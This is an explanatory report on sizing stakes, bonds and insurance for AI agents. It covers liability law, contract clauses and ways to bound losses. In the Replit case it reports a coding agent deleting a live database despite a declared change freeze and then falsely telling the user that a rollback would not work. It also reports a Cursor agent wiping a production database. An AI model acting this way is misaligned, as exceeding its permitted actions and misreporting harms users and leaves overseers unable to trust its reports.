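# Sizing Stakes and Insurance for AI Agents to the Worst Plausible Loss

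## What stakes and insurance do when an AI agent causes a loss

Stakes and insurance are two ways of paying for losses that AI agents cause. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions with real effects, such as moving money or changing software, with little or no human approval at each step. A stake (also called collateral or a bond) is money or another asset that someone locks away in advance and forfeits, wholly or partly, if the agent fails in a defined way. Insurance is a promise from another party to pay for a loss in exchange for a smaller upfront payment. The right amount for either is hard to choose because an agent can earn a few dollars on a job where it could lose thousands, and on most days it loses nothing.

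### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs the business-software community SaaStr, was building an app with a coding agent made by Replit. He described what he wanted in plain English, and the agent wrote and ran the code. On the ninth day the agent deleted the app's live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and nearly as many company profiles. Lemkin had already declared a freeze on all changes, and SaaStr counts eleven warnings about it in capital letters. When he asked about recovering the data, the agent falsely told him that a rollback would not work. Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered the data anyway.

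CPO Magazine's *Replit AI Meltdown Trashes Vibe Coding Project Amid Data Wipe* puts Lemkin's usage charges at about $607 for roughly a week, on top of a subscription of $25 or $35 a month. (The same article calls the deletion irrevocable, which Lemkin's own account contradicts.) He had also put in more than 100 hours of work. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, offered him a refund, according to SFist (2025), and Replit's staff worked through a weekend to start separating test databases from live ones. So Replit bore the refund and the repairs, leaving Lemkin with the lost time. The press accounts mention no payment from an insurer or from Anthropic, whose Claude models ran underneath Replit's agent, as The Stack noted.

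A refund returns the price of the service, which doesn't depend on the size of the harm. That mattered little in this case because a backup existed. Without one, 100 hours of lost work at an assumed $100 an hour would have come to $10,000, about sixteen times the usage bill, not counting the value of the records. The Stack doubted that there was much to lose, and called the app a pet project for which "production" was too grand a word. That may be right about Lemkin's app, but coding agents can also reach databases where there is much more to lose.

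PocketOS, a small firm that makes booking software for car-rental companies, had more at stake in April 2026. A Cursor coding agent doing a routine task in the firm's test environment deleted the live database in about nine seconds. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, describes 30 hours of disruption and the apparent loss of three months of reservations. Railway, which hosted the data, then restored it from disaster backups within half an hour of its chief executive hearing of the problem. Again, a backup reversed a data loss that money would otherwise have had to cover. It is unclear whether insurance would have paid. Salangsang (2026), in *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*, points out that cyber policies are written on the assumption that an intruder caused the loss, and this agent had used valid credentials.

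### The parties

Five parties recur in cases like these. The user is the person or firm the agent does the job for. The operator deploys the agent and sets its task and permissions. The developer builds the agent product, and the model provider supplies the AI model it runs on. An injured third party is anyone else harmed by the agent's actions.

One firm can fill several of these roles. PocketOS was both user and operator, Cursor was the developer, Anthropic was the model provider, and the rental companies were third parties who had never dealt with the agent. In Lemkin's case, he and Replit shared the operator's role. Lemkin set the task, but the design of Replit's platform determined what the agent could access. Lemkin says he never imagined that the preview version and the live app shared a database.

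A user's losses and a third party's losses call for different kinds of insurance. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) separates a policyholder's own losses, such as damaged data or interrupted business, from its legal liability to customers, partners or members of the public who sue. PocketOS's 30 hours of disruption were its own loss, while a claim by a rental company that had turned customers away would fall under liability.

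The law is unsettled on whether anyone owes such a claimant anything. Bramwell (2026), in *Can You Get Your Money Back*, calls the protections for people who hand tasks and purchases to an AI "murky". Lichtenberg (2026), in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, says that at present "nobody has to" repay a user whose agent loses $10,000. That is a fair description of what happens if the user does not sue, but it is too strong as a general claim because a court can still order damages.

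### A $2 fee and $1,000 at risk

The fee for a job tends to depend on the work involved, while the possible loss depends on the access the agent needs. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem to timing, because the user has to give the agent access to something valuable before anyone can check the result. The paper separates jobs that require such access from jobs that don't. If an agent makes a slide deck, the user risks only the fee and can protect it by withholding payment until the slides arrive. If an agent trades or converts currency, it must first control the user's own money, which this report calls entrusted funds, and withholding the fee doesn't protect that money.

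The Replit case does not quite fit this division. Lemkin entrusted the agent with no money beyond its charges, but it controlled his database. Hua and colleagues count codebases, credentials and data among the assets at risk, but their loss model covers only money because the value of the other assets depends so much on the case.

The Agentic Risk Standard is a proposed set of rules for handling the payments around a job. Its worked example is an agent that converts $10 into Canadian dollars for a $2 fee, with a $1 stake and a 20-cent insurance charge. The fee is a fifth of the sum at risk, so the example doesn't show how far a loss can exceed the fee. If the agent converted $1,000 for the same $2, one total loss would equal the fees from 500 jobs.

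The following example uses the steps of the standard with invented figures. The user pays the $2 fee into escrow, an account from which a third party releases money only when set conditions hold. The operator gets the $2 if a bank receipt shows that the conversion went through as agreed. Otherwise, the user gets it back. To cover the $1,000 itself, the user turns to an underwriter, which assesses the risk, prices it and promises to pay if the loss occurs. The underwriter requires the operator to lock up a stake of $300 and charges the user a premium, the price of the cover, of 40 cents. The policy has a deductible of $50, the first part of any loss, which the user bears, and a limit of $800, the most the policy will pay.

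The user releases the $1,000 only after that. If an evaluator later finds a failure that the policy covers, the operator loses some or all of the stake, which is called slashing. The slashed money goes toward the user's claim, and the underwriter pays the rest up to the limit.

| Loss on the job | Borne by the user | Taken from the operator's stake | Paid by the underwriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $40 | $0 | $0 |
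| $250 | $50 | $200 | $0 |
| $1,000 | $200 | $300 | $500 |

After a total loss, the user is therefore out $200: the $50 deductible and the $150 above the limit. The underwriter pays with its own money only when the loss exceeds $350. If the underwriter believes the agent will lose the whole $1,000 once in 2,000 jobs, and will never lose an amount between $350 and $1,000, its expected cost is $500 divided by 2,000, or 25 cents a job. The other 15 cents of the premium are the loading, which covers the underwriter's capital, running costs and profit.

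Under the standard, a user who finds 40 cents too much, or whose operator will not post the stake, can still go ahead without cover by signing a statement that accepts the whole risk.

### Three purposes, three amounts

Money set aside for a failure can compensate the victim, give the operator a reason to take care, and keep bad agents out of the market. People who argue about the right size of a stake often have different purposes in mind, and those purposes lead to different amounts even for a simple job.

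Compensating the user takes the full $1,000, and more if the failed conversion makes them miss a payment and owe a penalty. The money compensates the user equally whether it comes from the operator's stake or from an insurer.

Making an operator careful takes less money than covering the user's whole loss, but the money has to be the operator's own. Suppose the operator can double-check the destination account before each transfer for 10 cents, which halves the rate of total loss from one job in 1,000 to one in 2,000. With a stake of $300, the check is worthwhile because it saves the operator an average of 15 cents a job in forfeited money. With a stake of $100, it saves only 5 cents, and an operator who thinks only of the money will skip it. The check breaks even at a stake of $200. Insurance that the user buys gives the operator no reason to check, because the operator neither pays for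 it nor gains from it. Insurance that the operator buys against its own liability can even make it less careful, since people tend to take less care once someone else bears the loss, which insurers call moral hazard. Deductibles are partly meant to counter this, but they encourage care only in whoever has to pay them.

An even smaller stake can be enough to screen out bad operators. Suppose a second operator's agent loses the money once in 50 jobs, and the operator cannot improve it. The operator earns an average of $1.96 a job in fees, because it forfeits the fee when the agent fails. A $100 stake would cost it an average of $2 a job, making the business unprofitable, but would cost the careful operator only 5 cents. An underwriter can also screen operators through the premium. With the $300 stake in place, the bad agent would cost the underwriter an expected $10 a job, five times the agent's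 fee, and few users would pay that much.

So about $100 would screen out the bad agent, $200 would make the better operator careful, and $1,000 would fully compensate the user. These figures assume that someone always detects the failure and that the operator is honest. A thief who keeps the $1,000 and loses a $300 stake still gains $700.

A stake is money the operator cannot use for anything else, so demanding the largest amount every time, though simpler, can drive out reliable agents whose operators lack capital. A small, careful firm may not have $1,000 to lock up for each job that pays $2. Hua and colleagues treat this friction as one of the main things to measure in their simulation, in which a provider can refuse to post the stake. Insurance eases the problem because one pool of capital can back many jobs, most of which will not fail. Trout and colleagues credit insurance with enabling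 new industries by limiting each firm's downside, as well as with pricing risk, spreading good practice and assuring compensation.

### The worst plausible loss

To size cover for compensation, someone has to estimate the loss before it happens. The term "worst plausible loss" has a definite meaning only when a probability and a period are specified. Here it means the loss that an operator has only that probability of exceeding over that period, such as a 1-in-200 chance in any one year.

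Suppose the currency operator does 10,000 jobs a year and each has a one-in-2,000 chance of losing the whole $1,000. The expected loss, which is the probability-weighted average of all possible outcomes, is five failures, or $5,000 a year. Insurers start from this figure when they set premiums. If each job fails independently of the others, the worst plausible loss at one year in 200 is about twelve failures, or $12,000. The worst imaginable loss is $10 million, if every job fails, but under the same assumption the chance of that is negligible. A fault in software that all the jobs share could make many of them fail together, which would make very large losses much more likely.

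The loss is capped at $10 million only if the agent can touch nothing except the money handed to it. In Lichtenberg's example the agent makes an unauthorised bet with borrowed money, and losses on borrowed money can exceed the original sum. If an agent has access to a company's systems, the possible loss has no obvious limit. Because one can always imagine a larger disaster, the worst imaginable loss is a poor guide to how much to set aside.

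Two standard measures of the worst plausible loss are value at risk and expected shortfall. Value at risk is the loss that a firm has only a small, stated chance of exceeding. Expected shortfall, also called CVaR, is the average loss in the cases beyond that point. For example, a firm that runs a coding agent might face 1,000 equally likely outcomes next year. In 940 of them the agent causes no loss, in 50 it causes a loss of $10,000, in eight $200,000, and in two $5 million. The expected loss is $12,100.

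| Chosen probability | Value at risk | Expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year in 100 | $10,000 | $1,160,000 |
| 1 year in 200 | $200,000 | $2,120,000 |
| 1 year in 1,000 | $5,000,000 | $5,000,000 |

The value at risk at one year in 100 is smaller than the expected loss. It marks where the worst 1% of years begins but doesn't measure how bad those years are. The expected shortfall does, by averaging the losses in those years (in 1,000 years, eight at $200,000 and two at $5 million). The choice of probability matters as much as the choice of measure. Moving from one year in 100 to one in 1,000 multiplies the value at risk by 500 for the same agent.

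The two $5 million years contribute $10,000 of the $12,100 expected loss. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when rare, very large losses make up much of the total, as they do here. A firm that sets aside $200,000 can pay in full in 998 of the 1,000 years but falls $4.8 million short in each of the other two.

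## Who is liable for what an agent does

An AI agent cannot pay for the losses it causes, because the law does not treat it as a person. It cannot own money, make a contract in its own name or be a defendant in court. Li writes in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that AI agents are not legal persons in any jurisdiction, and that the law attributes their actions to their owners. Even if an agent controls the only key to a cryptocurrency wallet, the coins in it belong to whichever person or firm the law recognises as the owner.

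A loss therefore stays with whoever suffered it unless they have a claim against another person or a firm. How much cover each party needs depends on the claims others can bring against it. Trout and colleagues argue that operators, developers and model providers all need liability insurance.

In law, the older meaning of "agent" is a person or firm that acts for someone else, the principal, and under the principal's control. An employee who signs a purchase order is an agent in this sense. The Restatement of Agency, a summary of US common law that courts often follow, notes that a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent. "Legal agent" below always means a person or firm.

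### What the agent says and signs

The clearest ruling on an operator's liability for what its software tells people concerns the chatbot on Air Canada's website. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Air Canada did not allow claims after travel, and the chatbot linked to a page with the correct policy. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied for the discount, which the airline refused.

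In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, which was C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found negligent misrepresentation because the airline owed its customer, Moffatt, a duty of care but carelessly gave inaccurate information, and Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money. The damages put Moffatt in the position they would have been in without the error.

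This small-claims decision from British Columbia does not bind other courts, and it concerned a chatbot that answered questions, which is very different from an agent that moves money. Air Canada also relied on contract terms that it never showed to the tribunal, so an operator that submits a clear disclaimer as evidence might do better.

Under US law, a program can enter into a contract for its operator without anyone reviewing it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that acts without a person's review. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or saw the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act adds that the program's action must be legally attributable to the person it would bind. If a purchasing agent orders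 1,000 laptops instead of 10, the operator can't escape the contract merely by showing that no employee saw the order.

The operator has few other ways to avoid the contract. Section 10 of the uniform act lets an individual undo an error they made while dealing with someone else's program, if the program gave them no chance to correct it. This does not help an operator whose own program made the error. The operator can still plead mistake under ordinary contract law, but usually has to show that the other side knew of the error or should have known.

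Singapore's Court of Appeal considered whose knowledge matters when software makes a trade in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange, B2C2's trading software sold ether at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, and the court held that this broke its contract with B2C2. The judges looked at what B2C2's programmer had known and found that he had not written the software to exploit other people's mistakes. They based this approach on the programs being deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. Agents built on language models often aren't deterministic, so it is less clear whose knowledge a court would examine.

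The possible loss from a contract is the value of whatever the agent can promise. In one of Li's hypothetical cases, an agent that writes letters for an insurance claims adjuster misreads a shared inbox and sends a binding settlement offer to the wrong claimant. The adjuster's employer might owe the full settlement, even though the email cost almost nothing to send.

### Carelessness

People who have no contract with the operator usually have to prove negligence: that the operator owed them a duty of care, fell short of it, and so caused their loss. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand expressed the standard of care as an inequality. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

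B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of that harm. The currency operator's 10-cent check lowers the chance of losing $1,000 by one in 2,000, which is worth 50 cents, so an operator that skips it is negligent on this test.

But an operator that does the check has taken proper care, and is not liable in negligence for the one job in 2,000 that still goes wrong. A user with a contract has a stronger claim, because an operator that promised to deliver Canadian dollars is in breach if it does not, even if it was careful, unless it promised only to make a reasonable effort.

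Negligence claims against AI firms face two further difficulties. First, a thin audit trail and nondeterministic behaviour, both of which Li describes in two incidents involving the agent OpenClaw, make it hard to prove what the agent did and why. Second, many common-law courts refuse damages in negligence for purely financial loss, meaning loss that does not follow from an injury or from damage to the claimant's own property, unless the parties had a special relationship. The car-rental companies that used PocketOS could sue it under their contracts, but they had no contract with Cursor or Anthropic, and this rule would be an obstacle to a negligence claim against either firm for lost bookings.

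### Defective products

Under product liability, the claimant has to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but usually doesn't have to prove carelessness. For years it was unclear whether software counted as a product, but the EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) defines it as one. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still covers older ones.

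The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer, and a model provider can be liable as the maker of a defective component. If several firms are liable, the injured person can collect the full amount from any of them (joint and several liability). The directive also eases the burden of proof. Courts can order a firm to disclose evidence, and they must presume a defect or causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely.

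The directive does much less for the losses that agents typically cause. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. The directive excludes data used for professional purposes, and a purely financial loss does not by itself give a right to compensation. If the Replit and PocketOS deletions had happened in Europe under the new rules, the directive would not have covered them, because the databases held business data. It also would not cover the $1,000 that a currency agent sends to the wrong account.

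In 2022 the European Commission had proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. The directive would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Each member state's own law therefore still governs claims based on fault. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) reports renewed calls for liability legislation and interviews Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal left.

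In the US, product liability is mostly state law, and courts have differed over how it applies to software. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against Character Technologies, whose chatbot app a teenager had used before his suicide. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided the case. That case also involved a death, but when a product causes only financial loss, US courts generally limit the buyer to the remedies in the contract.

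Several bills would give injured third parties a more direct claim. A discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). Because the liability attaches to the model, it would fall first on the model provider, even if another firm had built the agent. PocketOS's rental companies might then have had a claim against Anthropic. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would also make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026).

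The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, has drafted a model product liability bill that treats frontier developers as manufacturers unless someone else has substantially altered the model. The bill would allow joint and several liability along the whole supply chain. None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026.

### When the vendor is a legal agent

An injured person can also argue that the firm supplying the AI was the operator's legal agent. In the leading case, Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software. He alleges that every application was rejected, including one he sent at 12:55 a.m. that was rejected within the hour. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers. Three US discrimination statutes define an "employer" to include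 "any agent" of an employer, and Mobley argued that Workday was such an agent.

In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed Mobley to proceed with his claim that Workday was liable as an agent of employers. Judge Rita Lin held that a firm can be liable in this way if an employer has delegated a traditional function, such as hiring, to it. Mobley alleged that Workday's software did more than apply employers' criteria by rote, because it recommended some candidates and rejected others.

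She tested Workday's position with a hypothetical vendor whose tool secretly screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. Employers that didn't know this would not be liable for intentional discrimination, so if the vendor weren't liable either, nobody would be.

Under the order, the agent that can be liable is Workday, the company, although Li summarises the ruling as treating the AI system as the employer's agent. The distinction matters for compensation because Workday, unlike software, has assets.

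Whether Workday is a legal agent depends partly on control. A principal normally directs its agent, but employers can't inspect the rules Workday's software uses to score people. In *Algorithm as Agent*, Chang (2026) argues that the right to control is enough, even if the principal rarely uses it. Employers can end the contract, switch features off, audit the results and overrule individual decisions. Chang would hold vendors liable if their software substantially influences the decision, but not if they supply only a tool, such as a database with no scoring.

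Under that distinction, the vendors of many AI agents would be liable, because these agents decide more than screening software does. But the claim against Workday depends on the words "any agent" in employment statutes, so a user whose currency agent lost $1,000 would need a different legal basis for suing the vendor.

The case is still far from a finding of liability. In May 2025 Judge Lin gave preliminary approval to a nationwide group claim for age discrimination, and in June 2026 a judge again refused to dismiss claims against Workday (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. According to *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), Workday asked the court on 10 November 2026 to break up that group and to reject wider classes that could include millions of applicants.

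Workday argues there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000. It also says applicants describe the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature as from the nearly 500 that had not. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

Vendors should worry about this route because of the size of the group. Each employer is liable only to its own applicants, while Workday supplies more than 11,500 organisations. If 15,000 people were each awarded $10,000, the total would be $150 million.

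### How contracts move the loss

A court decides who owes the injured person money. Contracts between the operator, the developer and the model provider then determine who reimburses whom, and standard terms usually leave most of the loss with the operator.

Three kinds of contract clause largely determine who pays for a loss. A disclaimer of consequential damages excludes losses that arise from the customer's particular circumstances, such as profit lost because a payment didn't arrive. A liability cap limits what one party can recover from the other, often to the fees paid over the past year. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses or legal claims. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, find that providers often disclaim consequential damages and leave users with uncompensated losses. They add that organisations keep human sign-off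 so that someone remains accountable, which reduces the saving from automation.

In a hypothetical case, a bookkeeping firm, the operator, uses a developer's agent to pay a client's suppliers. The agent misreads an invoice and sends $700,000 of the client's money to a fraudster. The suppliers stop delivering, which costs the client another $300,000 in lost business. A court orders the operator to pay the client $1 million.

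Under the standard terms, the developer disclaims consequential damages and caps its liability to the operator at a year's fees, $60,000. The model provider does the same with the developer, with a cap of $15,000. Under the negotiated terms, the developer indemnifies the operator for up to $800,000 of any client's claim, including lost business, and the model provider reimburses the developer for up to $250,000 of that.

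| | Standard terms | Negotiated terms |
|---|---|---|
| Operator bears | $940,000 | $200,000 |
| Developer bears | $45,000 | $550,000 |
| Model provider bears | $15,000 | $250,000 |
| Client recovers if the operator has only $100,000 | $160,000 | $900,000 |

The first three rows assume that everyone can pay. The last row assumes that the operator has $100,000 of its own and passes on whatever it receives from the developer. The client never agreed to the developer's terms and may never have seen them, yet those terms determine whether it loses $840,000 or $100,000. A stake or insurance policy meant to compensate the client fully would have to cover that loss, so nobody can size it from the agent's behaviour alone.

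The operator could do even worse under the standard terms. Lawyers often dispute whether money that a firm owes its own customer is a direct or a consequential loss. If a court called it consequential, the operator would not receive even the $60,000. The contract can also require the operator to indemnify the developer against claims arising from the operator's use of the agent. If the client then sued the developer directly and won, the operator would have to pay the whole $1 million.

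Some AI vendors indemnify their customers, but the best-known indemnities don't cover losses from an agent's actions. In 2023, Microsoft promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over what its Copilot tools generate, which would not help a firm whose agent had paid a fraudster.

The operator can cap its own liability too. If the client had accepted a cap of one month's fees, the court would probably have awarded it far less than $1 million. Courts often refuse to enforce such caps in cases of fraud and, in many places, gross negligence. A cap also doesn't bind strangers, who never agreed to it.

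Legislators have started to restrict these clauses. The revised EU directive bars firms from limiting or excluding their liability to an injured person by contract. The *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 US Senate bill, has separate provisions on developer and deployer liability and a title on "unconscionable" limits to liability. A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would void contracts that force others to indemnify a frontier developer. Under that model bill, the operator in the bookkeeping case would not have to reimburse a frontier model provider that the client had sued, but the developer's $60,000 cap would remain.

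### Giving the agent its own assets

Some lawyers and legislators have proposed a simpler arrangement in which the agent has its own fund and injured people claim against that. The European Parliament asked the Commission to consider this in a February 2017 resolution, which suggested that the most sophisticated autonomous robots might eventually become "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage they cause. The resolution also raised the possibility of limiting liability for manufacturers, owners and users who paid into a compensation fund or jointly took out insurance. Limiting liability in this way would not require treating the robot as a person, and it is closer to what a stake might do.

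Scholars often compare such a fund to the Roman *peculium*. Enslaved people in Rome could run businesses but could not own property or be sued. A master could let a slave trade with a set of assets, the *peculium*, which remained the master's property in law. Someone who had dealt with the slave could sue the master, but could normally recover no more than the value of the *peculium* plus any benefit that had reached the master's other property. Ugo Pagallo proposed a "digital peculium" for robots in *The Laws of Robots* (2013). The idea is attractive because people who deal with the machine know what assets are available to meet their claims, and its owner knows the maximum loss.

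The comparison fits AI agents less well than it first appears. A Roman master who had authorised the deal, or had put the slave in charge of a shop or a ship, owed the whole debt. An operator that deploys an agent to do a set task resembles the master who appointed a shop manager, so under the Roman rules its liability would have been uncapped. Where a master's liability was capped, he could deduct whatever the slave owed him before creditors got anything, so a stake locked with a third party is better security.

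*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, 2024) goes further and argues for giving advanced AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for wrongs. The main purpose is to give these systems something to gain from dealing peacefully with humans, and compensating victims is secondary. Shawn Bayern has argued since the 2010s that US company law already allows something similar, because software could in principle control a limited liability company that has no human members.

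The main objection to giving agents legal personality is that it would protect the people behind them. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in *Of, for, and by the people* (2017) that firms could use artificial persons as liability shields. An owner that decides how much money to give its agent has a reason to give it little. In 2018, more than 150 experts opposed electronic personality in an open letter to the European Commission. In October 2020, the European Parliament recommended liability rules based on the premise that AI systems have no legal personality. Idaho and Utah have since passed laws against granting it.

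It is also unclear what would count as the legal person. A developer can run thousands of copies of an agent, replace the underlying model overnight and delete any copy that owes money. A company can also disappear, but it has a registered name, filed accounts and directors whom a court can question.

Operators can limit what they can lose by putting each agent in its own ordinary company, without needing a new kind of legal person. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi owner had divided his cabs among ten companies, each with two cabs and the legal minimum of insurance, $10,000 a cab. A pedestrian injured by one of the cabs tried to sue the owner personally. New York's highest court held that thin assets and minimum insurance were not enough to make him liable, and that if the minimum was too low, the legislature should raise it. An operator with one company for each agent and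 a small stake in each would be in much the same position.

### Does a stake secure the liability or cap it?

Suppose the currency agent loses the user's $1,000 and the operator has posted a stake of $300. If the stake is security, the operator still owes the other $700, and the stake only makes the first $300 easy to collect. If the stake is a cap on liability, the operator owes only the $300.

The law ordinarily treats an operator's stake as security, so the operator still owes any damages above that amount. Similarly, a tenant who wrecks a flat owes the full cost of the repairs even if the deposit covers only part of it. A stake becomes a cap if the contract makes it the user's only remedy, or if a statute limits the operator's liability to that amount.

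The best argument for treating the stake as security rather than as a cap on liability is that nobody knows the worst plausible loss with much confidence. If the stake turns out to be too small, security makes the operator pay the rest of the loss instead of leaving it with the injured person, as a cap would. The operator had more control over the agent and probably knew more about it.

Security also gives the operator a better reason to be careful. The earlier break-even stake of $200 assumed that the operator could lose only the stake. If the operator expects to pay the full $1,000, the 10-cent check is worthwhile even with no stake. This incentive works only if the injured person can find the operator and the operator can pay, so it is weaker for operators that are judgment-proof (too poor to pay what a court orders).

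One argument for a cap is that the user knows how much a failure would cost and the operator doesn't. Suppose the user needs the Canadian dollars to complete a house purchase and will lose a $50,000 deposit if they don't arrive. With a failure rate of one in 2,000, unlimited liability for that deposit would cost the operator an average of $25 on a $2 job. Because the operator can't tell which users are buying houses, it would have to charge everyone more or turn work away. A user who knows the deposit is at risk can instead buy insurance or choose a safer method. A cap also lets a small operator calculate the most it can lose on a job, and it spares both sides a lawsuit over $700 that could cost more than that to fight.

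Whether the stake is security or a cap also matters to insurers. An insurer that has paid a claim can normally take over the policyholder's right to sue whoever caused the loss, which lawyers call subrogation. In the earlier example, the underwriter paid $500 after a total loss. It may get that money back if the stake is security and the operator is solvent, but it can't if the stake is a cap, and the premium has to reflect that. Two policies with the same limit on the same agent could reasonably have different prices for this reason alone.

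There is a good case for capping an operator's liability to a user who has seen the cap and can insure against losses above it. The case is much weaker for capping liability to strangers, who had no chance to refuse the job or to buy insurance for it. Only legislation can cap what the operator owes them, and legislators would have to decide how much uncompensated loss to leave with people who gained nothing from the agent.

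A liability cap needs exceptions, even if everyone accepts it. A US statute of 1851 generally lets a shipowner limit its liability to the value of the ship and its pending freight after the accident, but not if the cause was within the owner's "privity or knowledge". Under a similar condition, an operator that stole a user's money could not just forfeit its stake and keep the rest of the money.

Such conditions help only if the user can identify someone to sue. An operator that deals through an anonymous digital wallet may legally owe the full $1,000, but a user who can't identify the operator will collect only the $300 stake.

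## Finding the largest loss an agent could cause

An operator can estimate the worst loss by listing everything an agent can reach and working out how much of it the agent could spend, destroy or give away. This needs no history of failures, so the operator can do it before a new agent's first job.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) adapts the method banks use for loans. It multiplies the probability that an agent does something harmful by the severity of the harm and by the "blast radius", meaning the records, accounts, systems or dollars within the agent's reach. If each step has a probability h of causing harm, the probability of at least one harmful action in T steps is

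1 − (1 − h)^T

If the chance of failure at each step, h, is one in 1,000, the chance of at least one failure is 9.5% over 100 steps and 18.1% over 200. (The paper describes this growth as faster than proportional, but it is slightly slower.) A worst-case figure leaves out this probability and measures only the most damage the agent could cause if it fails.

### Making the list

The operator first lists every account, password and tool the agent can use, including those the job doesn't need, because an attacker who takes control of the agent can use those too. If a currency agent can also read its operator's stored passwords, the list includes everything those passwords open.

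The operator then puts a value on each asset. For a database, this is the cost of rebuilding it plus the business lost in the meantime. The operator also counts debts the agent can take on and contracts it can enter into.

The largest loss also depends on whether anyone can undo the damage. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* multiplies the chance of detecting the harm by the chance of then repairing it. If an operator notices 90% of failures and can reverse 80% of those, it recovers from 72% of all failures. This method is reasonable for an average, but a worst-case figure should count only recoveries that are close to certain, which rules out relying on a backup the agent can delete.

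Finally, the operator needs to know how fast the agent can repeat an action and how long it will take someone to stop it. For an agent that makes payments, the largest loss L is

L = min(M, c × r × t, d × n)

where M is the money within reach, c is the cap per payment, r is the number of payments per hour, t is the number of hours until someone stops the agent, d is the daily cap and n is the number of calendar days the failure touches. The operator can subtract anything it is sure to get back.

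### Two caps and a detection delay

Suppose an agent pays suppliers from an account that holds $2 million. It can send 40 payments an hour, day and night, and nobody can recall them. A fault makes it pay fraudsters until someone notices, which takes two hours in a good case and 72 hours over a weekend.

| Caps in force | Largest loss if stopped after 2 hours | Largest loss if stopped after 72 hours |
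|---|---|---|
| None | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| $5,000 per payment | $400,000 | $2,000,000 |
| $5,000 per payment and $25,000 per day | $50,000 | $100,000 |

Without caps, one payment can empty the account, so quick detection doesn't reduce the largest possible loss. With only the per-payment cap, the agent can lose $200,000 an hour and needs ten hours to empty the account. The daily cap of $25,000 reduces the largest possible loss much further and makes the per-payment cap almost redundant. Five payments reach the daily cap, so the per-payment cap helps only if someone stops the agent within about six minutes.

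The 72 hours count as four days because the allowance resets every midnight and a failure that starts on Friday evening continues into Monday. A two-hour failure that runs past midnight can use two days' allowance. A cap on spending in any 24-hour period would reduce the bounds to $25,000 for the two-hour failure and $75,000 for the 72-hour failure.

If the budget never resets automatically, the largest possible loss doesn't depend on how long a problem goes undetected. An agent with $60,000 that only a person can top up cannot lose more than $60,000, even if nobody checks on it for a month. *Bounded Agents* (2026) extends budget limits to agents that delegate work to other agents. Each resource is rated from 0 to 1 for the damage it could do, and software deducts from a budget before each action runs. The paper proves that a sub-agent can never reach more than the agent that delegated to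 it. The proof covers a single chain of delegation, so if one agent starts ten sub-agents at once, their combined damage stays within the budget only if all ten share it.

Caps also stop legitimate work. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes nested limits, from a sandbox that isolates the program to restrictions on files, network access, request rates and budgets. It notes that tighter limits leave the agent less capable. In the example, a person would have to pay any invoice above $5,000, and on a day with $40,000 of genuine invoices, some suppliers would have to wait.

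A cap limits the loss only if software enforces it. Lemkin's freeze was an instruction, and *Bounded Loops* (2026) points out that nothing between the agent's command and the database enforced it. The paper proposes setting spending ceilings before a run, but its authors found a defect in their own enforcement after proving their results. Everything an operator could have inspected looked correct. Asking which test would fail if someone deleted the enforcement code would have exposed the defect, and an underwriter could ask an operator the same question.

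### Losses that a spending cap does not limit

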